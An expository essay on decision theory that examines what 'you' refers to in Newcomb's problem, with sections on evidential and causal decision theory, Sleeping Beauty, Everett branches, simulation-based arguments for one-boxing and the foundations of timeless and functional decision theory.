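# Decision procedure or physical instance: what "you" refers to when you are predicted, simulated or split between Everett branches

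## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Its ordinary problems involve one chooser, at one place and time, whose act has effects only afterwards. In some thought experiments, however, a predictor builds a model of the agent and acts on it before the agent chooses. In others, a duplicate of the agent faces the same choice in another room, or a quantum event leaves several successors of the agent, each of whom has seen a different result. Advice such as "do what is best, given what you can affect" is then incomplete, because it is unclear what "you" refers to.

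One answer is that "you" refers to a physical instance, the particular body, brain or running computation that makes the choice at one place and time. The other is that it refers to a decision procedure, the rule or computation that takes in a described situation and returns a choice. Several physical instances can run the same procedure, so an agent who thinks of herself as a procedure may be making her choice in more than one place.

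### Newcomb's problem

Most of the debate goes back to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Beforehand, a predictor, whom much of the literature calls Omega, examined the agent and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The predictor is usually right, the agent knows all of this, and nobody can now change what the boxes hold.

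| | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's accurate record. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen the agent's choice, so an agent who takes one box will almost certainly leave with a million, and an agent who takes both will almost certainly leave with a thousand.

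The case for two-boxing starts from the fact that the predictor has already acted when the agent chooses. In every column of the table, the lower row pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists call this dominance, meaning that one act does better than another in every possible state of the world. Convinced two-boxers accept that people who take both boxes usually end up with $1,000, but they hold that an agent in that position could never have got the million.

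The dispute remains unresolved. Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the puzzle. Of these, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both, while the rest proposed ways of cheating or thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers slightly favoured taking both in a 2020 survey cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one.

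### Evidential and causal decision theory

Each argument has a general theory behind it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that gives the highest expected value when the agent conditions on having done it. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works through both for a predictor who is right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. In dollars, the evidential comparison is:

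*one-boxing: R × 1,000,000; two-boxing: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000.*

The first figure is larger when 2,000,000 × R exceeds 1,001,000, which means R > 0.5005. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing is worth $101,000. At 51% the figures are $510,000 and $491,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box even when the predictor does little better than a coin toss. The threshold depends on the prizes, and would rise to 0.55 if the large prize were ten times the small one.

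For CDT the relevant number is p, the agent's credence (degree of belief) that the opaque box is already full. The act cannot alter p, so it appears unchanged on both sides:

*one-boxing: p × 1,000,000; two-boxing: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000.*

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 for every value of p, and R drops out altogether.

The R in the evidential sum must be the accuracy this agent should expect given everything she knows about herself, which may differ from the predictor's overall accuracy. Neal illustrates this with a game-show story from other philosophers. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and it has asked one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that her box is empty before she chooses, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. According to Neal, this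 is no longer a Newcomb problem, because the conditional probabilities that favour one-boxing do not apply to her.

Defenders of CDT have a further argument, which Nozick gave in Gardner's column. A man does not know which of two men is his father, one of whom carried a gene that kills its bearers in their mid-thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son slightly prefers an academic career to professional baseball. Choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, yet Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to take up baseball for that reason, since his parentage does not depend on his career. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the essential feature that Newcomb's problem shares with such medical cases is that an inferior act is correlated with a good state that it does nothing to bring about. Nozick challenged one-boxers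 to say how the two cases differ.

One reply, from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), is that a causal reasoner who could bind himself before the predictor examined him would bind himself to one-box, because the resolution would cause the predictor to fill the box. The same reasoner has no motive to bind himself against an act that merely indicates a bad gene, because his resolution can't change whether he has the gene. Causal decision theorists can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes the position that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but still irrational to one-box when the time comes. But the contrast does show something particular to Newcomb's problem, which is that the content of the box depends on a forecast of how the agent's own reasoning will come out, whereas the gene predates any reasoning the son might do about his career.

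### Three candidates for "you"

How the predictor makes its forecast matters. Neal argues that a predictor could be modestly accurate by using statistics about the groups people belong to, but would have to simulate a person's thoughts to be nearly perfect. A simulation here is a computation, run by the predictor, that reproduces the agent's reasoning in detail. A predictor might also do something in between, reasoning correctly about what the agent will conclude without reproducing every step.

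Suppose the predictor ran the agent's decision procedure yesterday, or reasoned about it, and filled the box according to the output. If the agent's choice is an event in one body today, it comes too late to affect the box. If the choice is the output of the procedure, the predictor filled the box according to that choice. Yudkowsky's theory follows the second view and represents the decision-maker as a computational process. Under functional decision theory (FDT), agents should likewise choose as if setting the output of their procedure wherever it runs.

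"The procedure" is still too vague, because a person can be repeated in whole or in part. The distinctions Nate Soares draws in *Notes on Can you control the past* leave three candidates for what "you" refers to.

The narrowest reading of "you" is a single physical instance. On this reading, even a body or computation that resembles it perfectly is a different individual. This is the ordinary view of a person, and Soares argues against it.

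A wider candidate for what "you" refers to is every instance of the same full mental state. Suppose two physically identical copies of a person sit in rooms so alike that both will always make the same observations. Soares guesses that someone who knew all the physical facts would find no further fact about which copy is the person. On this view, "you" refers to both bodies until one sees something the other does not. When the person raises an arm, both bodies raise one, and Soares sees nothing mysterious in this, since neither body causes the other to move.

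The widest candidate for what "you" refers to is every instance of the same decision procedure. A decision procedure is a much smaller part of a person than the full mental state, so very different people may still settle a simple choice by the same steps. Soares's example is a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if both hunt the stag, but a player who expects to hunt alone does better to go after a hare. He and another player can each recognise the game, do the same short calculation and reach the same answer. He describes the calculation as governing both players, with neither controlling the other. Their acts would differ as soon as the task drew on personal detail, such as making up a drawing to amuse a child.

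Soares reserves "you" for the full mental state rather than for this last candidate. He says that his decision procedure can control what happens after each of its instances, including past ones, but that he as a whole person cannot. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, to whom Soares addressed the notes, replied that he identifies with his whole self. Carlsmith said that even if his algorithm also ran in a squid-like creature ten light-years away, it would still feel to him as though "I" controlled "something else". Soares concedes that the disagreement may be partly about how to define a word. He also grants that the procedure and the person are nearly the same for someone who is still wavering over Newcomb's problem and whose personality and recent reading affect the answer.

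*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) draws a similar distinction between exact copies of an agent, which have all the same observations, and "decision theoretic copies", which act as the agent does in all relevant situations. Its mathematical model leaves out observations, so it treats both kinds of copy alike. This simplification is reasonable for calculating payoffs, but it prevents the model from settling which kind of copy should be called "you".

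### Self-locating belief

An agent who identifies with a single physical instance may not know which instance that is. Self-locating belief is belief about which of several instances, places or times is one's own, given what the world as a whole is like. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought to wide attention. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

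Halfers answer 1/2, arguing that Beauty already knew the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so waking has taught her nothing about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3. They point out that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would follow heads.

Elga defends the second answer without relying on long-run frequencies. Beauty might be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, since the two wakings feel the same to her. The two tails situations therefore deserve equal credence. The researchers could also toss the coin after the Monday waking, and that should make no difference to her beliefs. If she then learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the fair coin would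 not yet have been tossed. So heads-and-Monday deserves the same credence as tails-and-Monday, and each of the three situations gets 1/3.

Elga accepts that, on this answer, Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 even though she has made no error in reasoning and has learned nothing that rules out any way the world might be. He explains that her own position in time has become relevant to how the coin landed, since a Tuesday waking can only follow tails. Halfers maintain that a belief about the coin should not change without new information about the coin.

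A person can also be unsure which body is theirs, just as Beauty is unsure which day it is. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) considers a man who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, and concludes that the man should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original. Soares would say that while the two remain exactly alike, there is no fact for the man to be unsure about. Their disagreement is limited, because Elga also holds that Beauty's Monday and Tuesday under tails belong to the same possible world. They still disagree about whether an agent who knows everything about the world needs to divide credence among positions within it. An agent who identifies with one instance does need to, at least if the instances' acts have different effects.

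### Everett branches

Quantum mechanics offers another way for one agent to become several. The theory assigns a number, the amplitude, to each possible state of a system. On the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett, a measurement with two possible results produces both, each in its own effectively separate course of events, called an Everett branch. The weight of a branch is its squared amplitude and serves as its probability, so amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give weights of 0.36 and 0.64. Gary Drescher therefore remarks, in an online discussion of such cases, that the odds of a quantum coin correspond to a real physical distribution of amplitude. Soares uses a quantum coin hidden under a hand to support his view of copies. He argues that before anyone looks, it makes no sense to ask whether the person is the one who will see heads or the one who will see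 tails, because those two have not yet separated. Making the coin heavily biased changes how much of the person's amplitude goes to each successor, but the question still makes no sense. Soares thinks that identical copies in separate rooms are analogous, though he presents this as a confident guess, and his appeal to physics will persuade only readers who accept the many-worlds interpretation.

### What depends on the choice of candidate

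The choice among the three candidates matters because it changes what an agent should do. Soares imagines Omicron, a weaker predictor than Omega, who cannot work out what a person would draw but can easily work out whether that person would one-box. Suppose that Omicron decides whether to fill the opaque box by running only the short calculation the agent uses to settle such problems, and that the agent cares about what she herself can bring about. If she is a single physical instance, and knows she is the one in front of the boxes, she cannot affect what is in the opaque box and should take both. If she is every instance of her full mental state, she should still take both, because nothing in Omicron's calculation shared that state. If she is every instance of her decision procedure, she was also at work in Omicron's calculation, so she should take one box and collect the million. If the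 predictor instead simulated her whole mind, the second answer would change to one-boxing. The first would become uncertain, because a single instance could no longer be sure that she was not the simulation.

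## The agent as one instance that may be the predictor's simulation

An agent who takes "you" to mean a single physical instance may still have a reason to one-box if the predictor simulated her. She might be the person whose choice comes too late to affect the opaque box, or the simulation whose choice determines what the predictor puts in it. If she follows CDT, she has to allow for both possibilities, and CDT can then recommend taking one box.

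### The argument

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published this argument on his blog in November 2005, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Neal (2006) gave a shorter version in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* and mentioned that the journal *Mind* had rejected a paper of his on the idea twenty years earlier.

Aaronson and Neal both start from a claim about what accurate prediction requires. Anything a person remembers while still undecided in front of the boxes can affect her choice. Aaronson imagines someone who remembers a summer camp, a counsellor there and a hidden candy bar, counts the letters in the three names, and takes one box because the total, 27, is odd. To be reliably right about people like him, a predictor needs a model that includes the camp. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete" because anyone who can predict this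 one choice should be able to predict everything else about the person. Neal adds that anyone who wants the problem treated as a serious paradox should at least hint at how a predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backwards causation.

The simulation has the agent's memories and thinks her thoughts, so any test she tries on herself has the same result for both. Aaronson points out that if she pinches herself to prove that she is real, the simulation does the same. On this argument, she has no grounds to be certain that she is the original, and should give some credence to being the simulation.

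The agent can then use ordinary causal reasoning. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real opaque box. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is the better act in only one of the two situations. Neal uses the same point against Nozick's argument that a friend who could see into both boxes would always advise taking both. If the agent is the simulation, there may be no friend, and a friend who understood the situation would advise taking one.

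Aaronson's wording mixes this argument with another. He defines "you" as "anything that suffices to predict your future behavior", and says that the agent leads a double life inside the predictor's head, which suggests that she is both instances at once. Cooper and colleagues separate the two ideas. An agent who is unsure which instance she is can influence either her physical choice or the prediction, but never both. Other theories, including Yudkowsky's, place the agent's decision upstream of both. Only the agent who is unsure which instance she is fits the narrow meaning of "you".

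Readers of the blog disputed the claim that prediction needs a full simulation. One, commenting as Wolfgang, said the predictor only has to forecast which box the person picks, and that simulating a small part of the brain might be enough. Aaronson replied that a person could base the decision on any memory or feeling she liked. When another reader doubted that people can do this, he narrowed his claim to say that the predictor needs enough power to forecast the choice and whatever the choice might depend on, and that it creates another instance of the person at least for the moment of choosing.

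Wolfgang also raised a harder difficulty, which Aaronson answered only with a joke. If the argument became famous, the predictor could check whether a person knew and accepted it, and predict one-boxing on that basis. Taking both boxes would then be the better choice. This is a real difficulty for a causal reasoner, because the more settled her disposition to one-box, the less the predictor needs to simulate her, and the weaker her grounds for thinking she might be the simulation.

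### What the choice is worth

How weak those grounds can become before the recommendation changes depends on the prizes. Let *c* be the agent's credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that in either case she wants the original to have the money. One-boxing is then better than two-boxing by

*c × 1,000,000 − (1 − c) × 1,000.*

If she thinks it equally likely that she is either instance, the expected payoff from one-boxing is $499,500 higher than from two-boxing. One-boxing is the better choice whenever her credence *c* that she is the simulation exceeds 1/1,001. If the transparent box held $100,000 instead of $1,000, *c* would have to exceed 1/11.

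Neal extended the argument to EDT in 2026. For a predictor who is right with probability R, he puts the evidential advantage of one-boxing at $999,000 × R, while the causal advantage is $499,500 whatever R is. When R is close to 1, the evidential advantage is about twice the causal one. Neal explains that the causal figure includes only the effect of one instance's choice, while the evidential figure also includes what the other instance will probably do. If both instances take one box instead of two, the original gains 2 × $499,500 = $999,000.

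The causal figure stays the same whatever the predictor's accuracy only because Neal assumes that the predictor always acts on the simulation's choice, so a forecast is wrong only when the original and the simulation choose differently. He also mentions another source of error, a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly after a good simulation. If the assistant reverses the contents of the opaque box three times in ten, a simulation that takes one box raises the chance of a full box only from 30% to 70%. The advantage of one-boxing then falls to half of $400,000 minus half of $1,000, or $199,500. Accuracy therefore matters to a causal reasoner when errors weaken the link between the simulation's choice and the contents of the box.

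Neal concedes that someone could refuse to call this Newcomb's problem, because participants are supposed to know that the boxes are already full or empty when they choose, and an agent who may be the simulation does not know that. He says that if the problem requires this knowledge, a genuine Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible, and if it doesn't, such a problem is possible and one-boxing is correct. He can keep CDT in either case, since he thinks that people should take both boxes when the predictor relies only on statistics about groups. A committed two-boxer can accept the whole calculation and reply that it applies to a different problem from Nozick's.

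### A predictor who simulates only sometimes

With one simulation and one original, there are always two instances, so it is natural to split credence evenly between them. The split becomes controversial when the number of instances is uncertain. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who is right 75% of the time. It tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. An agent who one-boxes therefore finds the million with probability 3/4, and an agent who two-boxes finds it with probability 1/4. Before the coin toss, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000.

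An agent who finds herself in front of the boxes is now in the position of Sleeping Beauty. There is one instance of her if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails.

| Where she might be | Effect of taking one box, not two | Thirder's credence | Halfer's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, original | −$1,000 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, original | −$1,000 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails, simulation | +$1,000,000 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

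For the thirder, one-boxing is better by a third of $1,000,000 less two thirds of $1,000, which is about $332,667. For the halfer, it is better by a quarter of $1,000,000 less three quarters of $1,000, which is $249,250. Both take one box, but only the thirder's figure can be multiplied by the expected number of instances to give the whole effect of the policy, as calculated in advance. There is an even chance of one or two instances, so the expected number is 1.5, and 1.5 × $332,667 is about $499,000. This works because the thirder's credences, unlike the halfer's, are proportional to the number of instances she should expect in each position.

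The halfer goes wrong if the transparent box holds $400,000 and everything else stays the same. In advance, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $650,000. The thirder calculates an advantage of about $66,667 for one-boxing, and 1.5 times that is the $100,000 difference between the two advance values. The halfer weighs a quarter of $1,000,000 against three quarters of $400,000 and finds two-boxing better by $50,000, so she departs from the policy she would have wanted to commit to. A causal reasoner who wants her choices to agree with the best policy therefore has a practical reason to be a thirder, although that reason is not evidence about how the coin landed.

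### Several simulations, and when to randomise

Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a person perfectly. Quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown physical state without disturbing it, and nobody knows whether the coarser features of a brain, which a predictor might measure safely, are enough to determine the person's choices. He guesses that a simulation could be conscious and very similar to the participant, but that for some people it would have a significant chance of deciding differently. The predictor might therefore run the simulation several times, with random variation in place of what it could not measure, and predict the majority decision.

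He works through the case of three simulations. To keep it manageable, he assumes that the instances differ only because they deliberately randomise, each taking one box with the same probability *p*. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so the original's expected payoff is

*1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + 1,000 × (1 − p).*

This is highest when *p* is about 0.99983. An agent who takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times expects eight cents more than an agent who always takes one. There is no such gain with a single simulation, because the payoff is then 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1. Aaronson had noted the same payoff for a predictor who fills the box with a probability equal to the agent's own probability of one-boxing.

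An agent inside the situation can reach the same answer. She assigns probability 1/4 to being the original, in which case one-boxing costs her $1,000, and 3/4 to being a simulation, in which case her choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree. If each one-boxes with probability *p*, they disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the expected loss from one-boxing equals the expected gain at *p* = 0.99983. She would prefer to take both boxes if she expected her other instances to one-box more often than that, because they would disagree too rarely, and to take one box if she expected them to one-box slightly less often.

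The same reasoning also supports a much worse policy. Suppose she expects all her other instances to take both boxes. If she is a simulation, the other two are certain to outvote her, and if she is the original, she gains $1,000 by taking both. Two-boxing is therefore also stable, and it leaves the original with $1,000. Uncertainty about which instance she is allows a causal reasoner to choose the better policy but doesn't require her to.

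Neal thinks the benefit of randomising refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must always make the same choice. It does if "the same choice" means the final act. An advocate of the wider readings of "you" could answer that the instances share the probability *p* but randomise separately.

### Dependence without literal simulations

Results of this kind go back to economists' work on forgetful decision-makers. Cooper and colleagues restate a theorem from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) about agents who make the same choice at several points and cannot tell those points apart. If a policy is best in advance, a causal reasoner with thirder credences can follow it without wanting to deviate. Jessica Taylor stated a similar result in the title of a 2016 post, *In memoryless Cartesian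 environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. UDT is updateless decision theory, which selects the policy that looks best before any observation, and SIA, the self-indication assumption, is the general form of the thirder's rule.

The reason is the same as in the coin-tossing example. The thirder's causal advantage for an act, multiplied by the expected number of instances, equals the rate at which the policy's expected payoff changes as the agent shifts slightly towards that act. At the best policy, no small shift raises the expected payoff, so no single act looks better to the thirder than following the policy. Decision theorists call a policy ratifiable when an agent who expects to follow it has no wish to depart from it. The best policy is always ratifiable in this setting, but other policies can be too, such as universal two-boxing in Neal's example.

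Cooper and colleagues ask how far this extends when the predictor, or whoever else resembles the agent, runs no simulation. They describe the resemblance with a dependence function *F*, which maps the probability *p* that the agent performs an act to the probability that the other party does the matching thing. *F(p)* is *p* for a perfect predictor, 0.25 + 0.5*p* for the coin-tossing predictor, and 3*p*² − 2*p*³ for one who follows the majority of three simulations.

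Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players are identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and decides twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates. She believes that when she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability

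*F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.*

The story doesn't mention a simulation, but the same formula would result if Theodora, at each waking, ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Two wakings would make six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder in her position has credence 6/7 that she is in one of Theodora's simulations.

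If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is a simulation, cooperating helps only when one of the other two simulations at that waking cooperates, the other defects, and Theodora cooperates at her other waking. The loss and the expected gain balance when Dorothea cooperates with probability of about 0.88 or about 0.36. Judged in advance, 0.88 is the best policy, with an expected payoff of about 2.19, and 0.36 is the worst, at about 1.68. Always defecting, which yields about 2.08, is also ratifiable. The method therefore allows the best policy, but also two others that a sensible agent would want some further reason to reject.

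A fixed number of simulations can model the dependence exactly only if the dependence function is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts that can be written with no negative coefficients. In a second version of the story, *F(p)* is the square root of 0.8*p* + 0.1, which is not a polynomial. Cooper and colleagues offer two solutions. If the function is continuous (it has no sudden jumps), a sequence of models with more and more simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. Some sequence of ratifiable policies in those models then approaches the set of policies that are best in advance. If the function is also differentiable (it has a definite slope at each point), Dorothea can instead model just the effect of small departures from the policy she expects to follow. Both methods support always cooperating, which is the best policy in advance in this version.

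They also give a method that uses no simulations and weights each party by how its behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. It gives the same policies as the simulation models wherever both apply.

In these models, the predictor learns from a simulation only which act it ends up performing. This fits awkwardly with the original story about predictors, because a predictor who could read an agent's source code might work out the probability *p* itself from a single run. Cooper and colleagues tried building this into the agent's beliefs and found that the resulting advice was neither intuitive nor compatible with the policy that is best in advance.

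The method fails when the payoff jumps suddenly as the agent's probability of one-boxing changes, which happens in Nozick's own version of the problem. Neal notes that the predictor in that version leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomises. An agent certain to one-box therefore gets the million, while an agent who one-boxes with probability 0.9999 gets at most $1,000. No fixed number of sampled choices could reproduce this jump, because an agent whose probability of one-boxing is close enough to 1 would usually one-box in every sample, just as an agent certain to one-box would.

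Better self-locating beliefs cannot always fix the problem, as a small extension of the case shows. Suppose that two clerks each decide whether to approve the million, that each approves only if the agent is certain to one-box, and that one approval is enough. The best policy is to one-box with certainty. Suppose the agent expects to follow this policy but considers taking both boxes just this once. If she is one clerk's simulation, her deviation changes nothing, because the other clerk still approves. If she is the real agent, she gains $1,000. Two-boxing therefore looks better to her as long as she gives any positive credence to being the real agent, so the best policy is not ratifiable.

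Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that, with discontinuous dependence, there are problems in which no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the best policy acceptable to CDT. They call a theory reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, gives no credence to situations that cannot arise under her policy, and treats her act as making the copy's matching act more likely. They also show that their positive results need the assumption that the parties randomise independently each time they choose.

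### Whether the simulation is conscious

The argument works only if the agent cannot rule out that she is the simulation. She could rule it out if she knew that simulations have no experiences, since she knows that she has some. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how its states work, not on what it is made of. He accepts that someone who rejects functionalism may regard the simulation as a zombie, which behaves like a person but isn't conscious. In that case he would treat the simulation like a forecast from group statistics and take both boxes.

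An agent can doubt functionalism and still have reason to one-box. If she thinks a detailed simulation of her has a 1% chance of being conscious, and that she would be equally likely to be either instance if it were, her credence that she is the simulation is 0.5%. With the standard prizes, the expected value of one-boxing is then about $4,005 higher than that of two-boxing. She should take both boxes only if she puts the chance that the simulation would be conscious below about 0.2%.

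Cooper and colleagues suggest a more radical reply, that consciousness may be irrelevant. Perhaps an agent should count as a possible location for herself anything that is certain to act exactly as she does, even if the predictor runs no literal simulation. The argument would then avoid the dispute over zombies. However, the original version required only an ordinary kind of uncertainty, about which of two conscious beings the agent was. Someone who is sure that a forecast has no point of view will be sure that she is not a forecast, and will want to know why matching behaviour should make her doubt it.

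### Whether the simulation cares about the original

The calculations above also assume that the simulation wants the original to be rich. The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after it chooses, so it will never receive the contents of either box. Neal considers a simulation that cares only about its own fate. An agent with these preferences should choose as if she were the original, because if she is the simulation, her choice affects nothing she values. CDT then recommends two-boxing again, for the usual reason.

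When a reader raised the possibility of living in a simulated world, Aaronson avoided the problem by stipulating that the agent's goal is to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real one. In Neal's 2006 version, the agent either sympathises with the original or intended all along to give the money to charity. The charitable aim removes the difficulty, since a simulation that wants the charity to have a million dollars has as much reason to one-box as anyone else who wants that.

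Neal (2026) argues that if an agent wants the money for herself, it would be bizarre for her simulation to be indifferent to the original, because the simulation has nearly all the original's thoughts and is never sure that it is not the original. He also doubts that the selfish attitude is coherent. It requires a special concern for "me" that does not extend to people who closely resemble me, but who I am changes from minute to minute, so the same attitude would leave me with no concern for my future self.

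An egoist can resist that last step. Her future self will grow out of her present self and remember it, whereas the original will remember nothing of what the simulation did. Caring about her future self but not the original may be unattractive, but it is based on a real difference. However, the argument requires only a little concern for the original. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, she should still take one box as long as, in the simulation, she would value a dollar for the original at more than a thousandth of what the original would value it.

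Neal sets aside the further worry that there may be no original and no money, only the simulation, though he admits it would be a major concern in practice. This possibility should not change the choice, because both acts are worth the same if nobody will ever receive anything. The comparison therefore depends on the cases in which somebody does.

### How many simulations to count

A predictor that runs one simulation could run a second and ignore the result. The chance that the agent is the original would then fall from 1/2 to 1/3, although nothing relevant to the box would have changed. Cooper and colleagues argue more generally that a model with N + 1 simulations can reproduce any dependence that a model with N can. When the simulations are only a way of describing a resemblance, no fact determines the right number of simulations.

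This ambiguity does not affect a thirder's decision. If one idle simulation is added to the standard problem, she has credence 1/3 in being the simulation that determines the prediction and 1/3 in being the original. Her expected gain from one-boxing is then $333,000. Multiplied by the three instances, this gives $999,000, the same total as without the idle simulation (2 × $499,500). Cooper and colleagues prove that the set of ratifiable policies is the same whichever of the equivalent simulation models the agent adopts.

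Adding simulations that the predictor doesn't consult can change a halfer's choice. Suppose the predictor who simulates only on tails, with the standard prizes, runs 2,000 simulations and consults just one. The halfer keeps credence 1/2 in heads and spreads the other half over 2,001 instances. Her credence that she is the one simulation that matters drops to about 1/4,000, and two-boxing now looks better by about $250. The thirder still one-boxes. Her advantage from one-boxing is much smaller than before, about $498.50, but multiplied by an expected 1,001 instances it again gives $499,000.

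The theorem does not settle how to count exact duplicates, which do not choose independently and so fall outside its assumptions. Neal asks whether an artificial intelligence and its exact duplicate, running on two computers in identical surroundings, would be two conscious beings or one. Neal also asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors would contain two conscious beings.

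A deeper difficulty is what the credences mean. In the square-root version of the twins' story, one of the methods that Cooper and colleagues use gives Dorothea credence 2/3 that she is at one of Theodora's wakings, and another gives her 5/6. Both support always cooperating, so she can act without choosing between them. But she would normally expect her evidence about where she is to favour one credence over the other, and here it does not. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. Since such different beliefs support the same policy, it is natural to suspect that the real reason for following the policy is its advantage when judged in advance, and that the agent's uncertainty about her location has been adjusted to fit.

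## The agent as a decision procedure with many instances

An agent who thinks she might be the predictor's simulation takes one box because she is unsure where she is. Timeless decision theory and its successor, functional decision theory, recommend one-boxing even to an agent who has no such doubt. Both theories treat a choice as the output of a computation, and that output is the same wherever a brain or machine carries out the computation correctly.

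### Uncertainty about a calculation

Yudkowsky builds timeless decision theory on an observation about calculators. Suppose a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone who hasn't done the multiplication knows only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and thinks the two equally likely. If she treated the displays as independent, she would assign a 25% chance to the first number appearing in Mongolia and the second on Neptune. She would pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if this happens, and she would lose, because two working calculators must show the same answer.

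Even if she knew every circuit in both calculators, she could still learn what the one on Neptune will display by looking at the one in Mongolia, because she doesn't know the answer to the sum. By contrast, if she knew the complete physical state of two dice as they left the hand, she would normally learn nothing more about one by seeing how the other landed. To account for the link between the calculators, Yudkowsky adds the unknown answer to the causal diagram as a node with an arrow to each display.

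Yudkowsky treats decisions in the same way. In his example, Andy's mind runs on a computer, and experimenters can copy it exactly. They copy him at 7 a.m., put the copy through the same experience that Andy will have, and fill the opaque box according to the copy's choice. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. An observer who had inspected Andy's 7 a.m. state but could not work out his choice from it would still learn something about that choice by watching the copy. Yudkowsky's diagram therefore has a node for the output of the computation that Andy and the copy share, with arrows to both choices.

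The diagram only describes beliefs, and Andy and an outside observer can both use it. Timeless decision theory adds a rule for acting. Andy works out how good the world would be under each possible output of the shared computation, and then returns the output for which it would be best. If the output is one-boxing, the copy takes one box, the experimenters supply the million and Andy collects it.

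Yudkowsky objects that causal reasoners treat their own case as an exception. A causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games can predict from the next player's choice what the box will contain. When his own turn comes, he treats his decision as independent of everything that produced it and imagines taking one box while the copy takes two. If he knows that both run the same computation, he knows this is impossible.

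### Functional decision theory and its formula

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a more general version of the theory, based on subjunctive dependence. Two systems are subjunctively dependent when their behaviour varies together because both compute the same function, whether or not either causes the other. For example, a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are subjunctively dependent when they do the same sum. If both happen to be pink, that match is a coincidence, because buying a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

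The formula for FDT is:

*FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).*

*P* is the agent's probabilities, *x* is what she has observed, *V* is the value of the outcome and *E* is an expected value. *G* is a graph of what depends on what, including logical as well as causal dependence. The *do* operation sets one variable to a chosen value, updates everything that depends on it in *G*, and leaves the rest unchanged. "Argmax" means that the agent picks the act *a* with the highest expected value. The formula isn't circular, even though FDT appears on both sides, because on the right FDT is the name of a variable in the agent's model, and she can reason about that variable before she knows its value.

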